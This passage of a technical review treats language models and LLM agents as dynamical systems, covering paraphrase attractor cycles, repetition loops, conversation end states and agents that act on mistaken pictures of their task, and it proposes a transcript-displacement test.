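F A ∧ G [(A → (¬C U B)) ∧ (B → (¬A U C)) ∧ (C → (¬B U A))].

After an A, there must be a B before any C, and similarly for the other two.

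One skipped step makes this formula false, whatever the agent does afterwards. Replacing F A with G F A and G[…] with F G[…] gives a weaker formula, which requires only that the order hold from some time onwards. The bare cycle satisfies the weaker formula after the displacement, even though the skipped meal is never cooked.

If all that matters is that served food has been cooked, a reward that depends on the current state is enough, because the food is either raw or cooked when it is served. The objective has to include the order of the steps only when the order matters for its own sake or when earlier steps leave no trace in the world.

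### Language models that read their own output

A language model whose output becomes its next input is also a dynamical system, and several recent studies have looked for attractors and cycles in such loops.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The wording soon alternated between two groups of similar versions. The similarity between each text and the one two rounds earlier, where 1 is an exact match, was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. The alternation continued when they picked one of four prompts at random each round, and when they switched among four models. This pattern resembles a limit cycle with a period of two, since the wording changes every round and never lingers near one version.

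Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, found that repeated paraphrasing converged to a single region, while repeated negation wandered without settling. Tacheny also defined a third regime, in which a loop keeps returning to several regions in turn, but did not observe it. The paraphrasing result is compatible with that of Wang and colleagues, who compared spelling where Tacheny compared meaning. Two wordings of one sentence can therefore be two states in Wang and colleagues' study and one in Tacheny's.

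Conversations between models also settle into characteristic regions. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, it ended in a region of its own, whatever the topic. For every model, the distance to the nearest other model's region was greater than the spread of its own endpoints.

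Ko and Geiping also describe an earlier finding by Anthropic that looks more like a sequence. At least 90 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. The order is reproducible and has an end state, as in an open heteroclinic channel. But the order alone is not evidence of saddles, because a steady drift towards the end state would produce the same three phases.

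The most detailed mathematical results concern an unusual kind of loop. Normally a model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) and reads it back. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) instead kept the prompt fixed and fed models an average of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The loop either repeated a text or became chaotic, depending on the temperature (the randomness setting) and on a constant push to the model's internal state. Jones proved that the loop has an attracting orbit of period 8 for one small model.

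Jones also found places where a stable orbit meets an unstable one and both vanish. Trajectories linger where the orbits used to be, and the predicted delay was correct to within one step in 42 of 48 cases. These places are ghosts, like the slow region that a vanished equilibrium leaves behind. They show that a language model can stay near a state that no longer exists, but ghosts are not saddles, and the system Jones studied differs from ordinary text generation.

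In ordinary generation, the best-studied recurring pattern is a repetition loop, in which the model keeps repeating a phrase. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, studied how the small models GPT-2 and Pythia escape these loops. In one run at a temperature of 0.55, GPT-2 entered two loops, stayed in each for more than a hundred tokens and left both.

The escape times follow the law for attractors, even though this looks like a visit to two saddles. The barrier to escape is the gap between the model's score for the repeated token and its score for the next most likely token. It rises over the first few repetitions and levels off at a median of 4.2 in GPT-2. With a barrier of that size, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.25 makes an escape about 4,400 times rarer. Near a saddle, halving the noise would only lengthen each stay by a fixed amount.

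Farid saw a looser kind of recurrence in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that writes out its reasoning. At a temperature of 0.2, it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of 18 attempts at school mathematics problems hit the length limit. It reached an answer in 28 per cent of attempts, compared with 61 per cent at a temperature of 0.6.

### Language-model agents

Agents that use tools also receive information from outside, which can interrupt a loop. Song and Cai (2026), in *World Model Science*, studied such agents in customer service, simulated household tasks and information searches. At each step, they inferred from the log what the agent took the situation to be and compared this with the true situation.

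Agents often kept taking individually valid actions after their picture of the task had become wrong. Song and Cai measured this as a gap that reaches 1 when an action is valid but the picture is completely wrong. In general assistant tasks, the gap was 0.857 when agents drew intermediate conclusions. This resembles the bare cycle's response to the displacement test, since each action follows acceptably from the last although an earlier step has failed. But the mistakes arose naturally and the agents were not repeating a cycle, so a plan-follower with a misplaced marker fits these results equally well. In the household tasks, wrong beliefs were shallow and agents could recover from them.

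Nobody has shown a language model, or an agent built on one, moving along a chain of saddles. Farid's review of about 200 papers lists no study of saddles or ghosts in text generation. The closest result is Jones's vanished orbits.

Mierski and Pilarczyk's method for detecting itinerancy could help look for one, but it needs far longer trajectories than the 15 rounds of paraphrasing or the 20 turns of the debates. A language model's full state also never recurs, because the text it has read keeps growing, so the method would have to use a summary of the state, such as the current subtask. If recurring subtasks appeared, varying the temperature would help show whether the time spent in each follows the logarithmic rule for saddles or the exponential rule for attractors.

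The displacement test doesn't need such long runs. For a language-model agent, the transcript of its earlier actions can serve as the plan-follower's marker. An experimenter could change the agent's surroundings and either leave the transcript alone or add a false record that the skipped step took place. If the agent goes back to the skipped step in the first case but carries on in the second, it is relying on the transcript. An agent that inspects the food would cook it in both cases.
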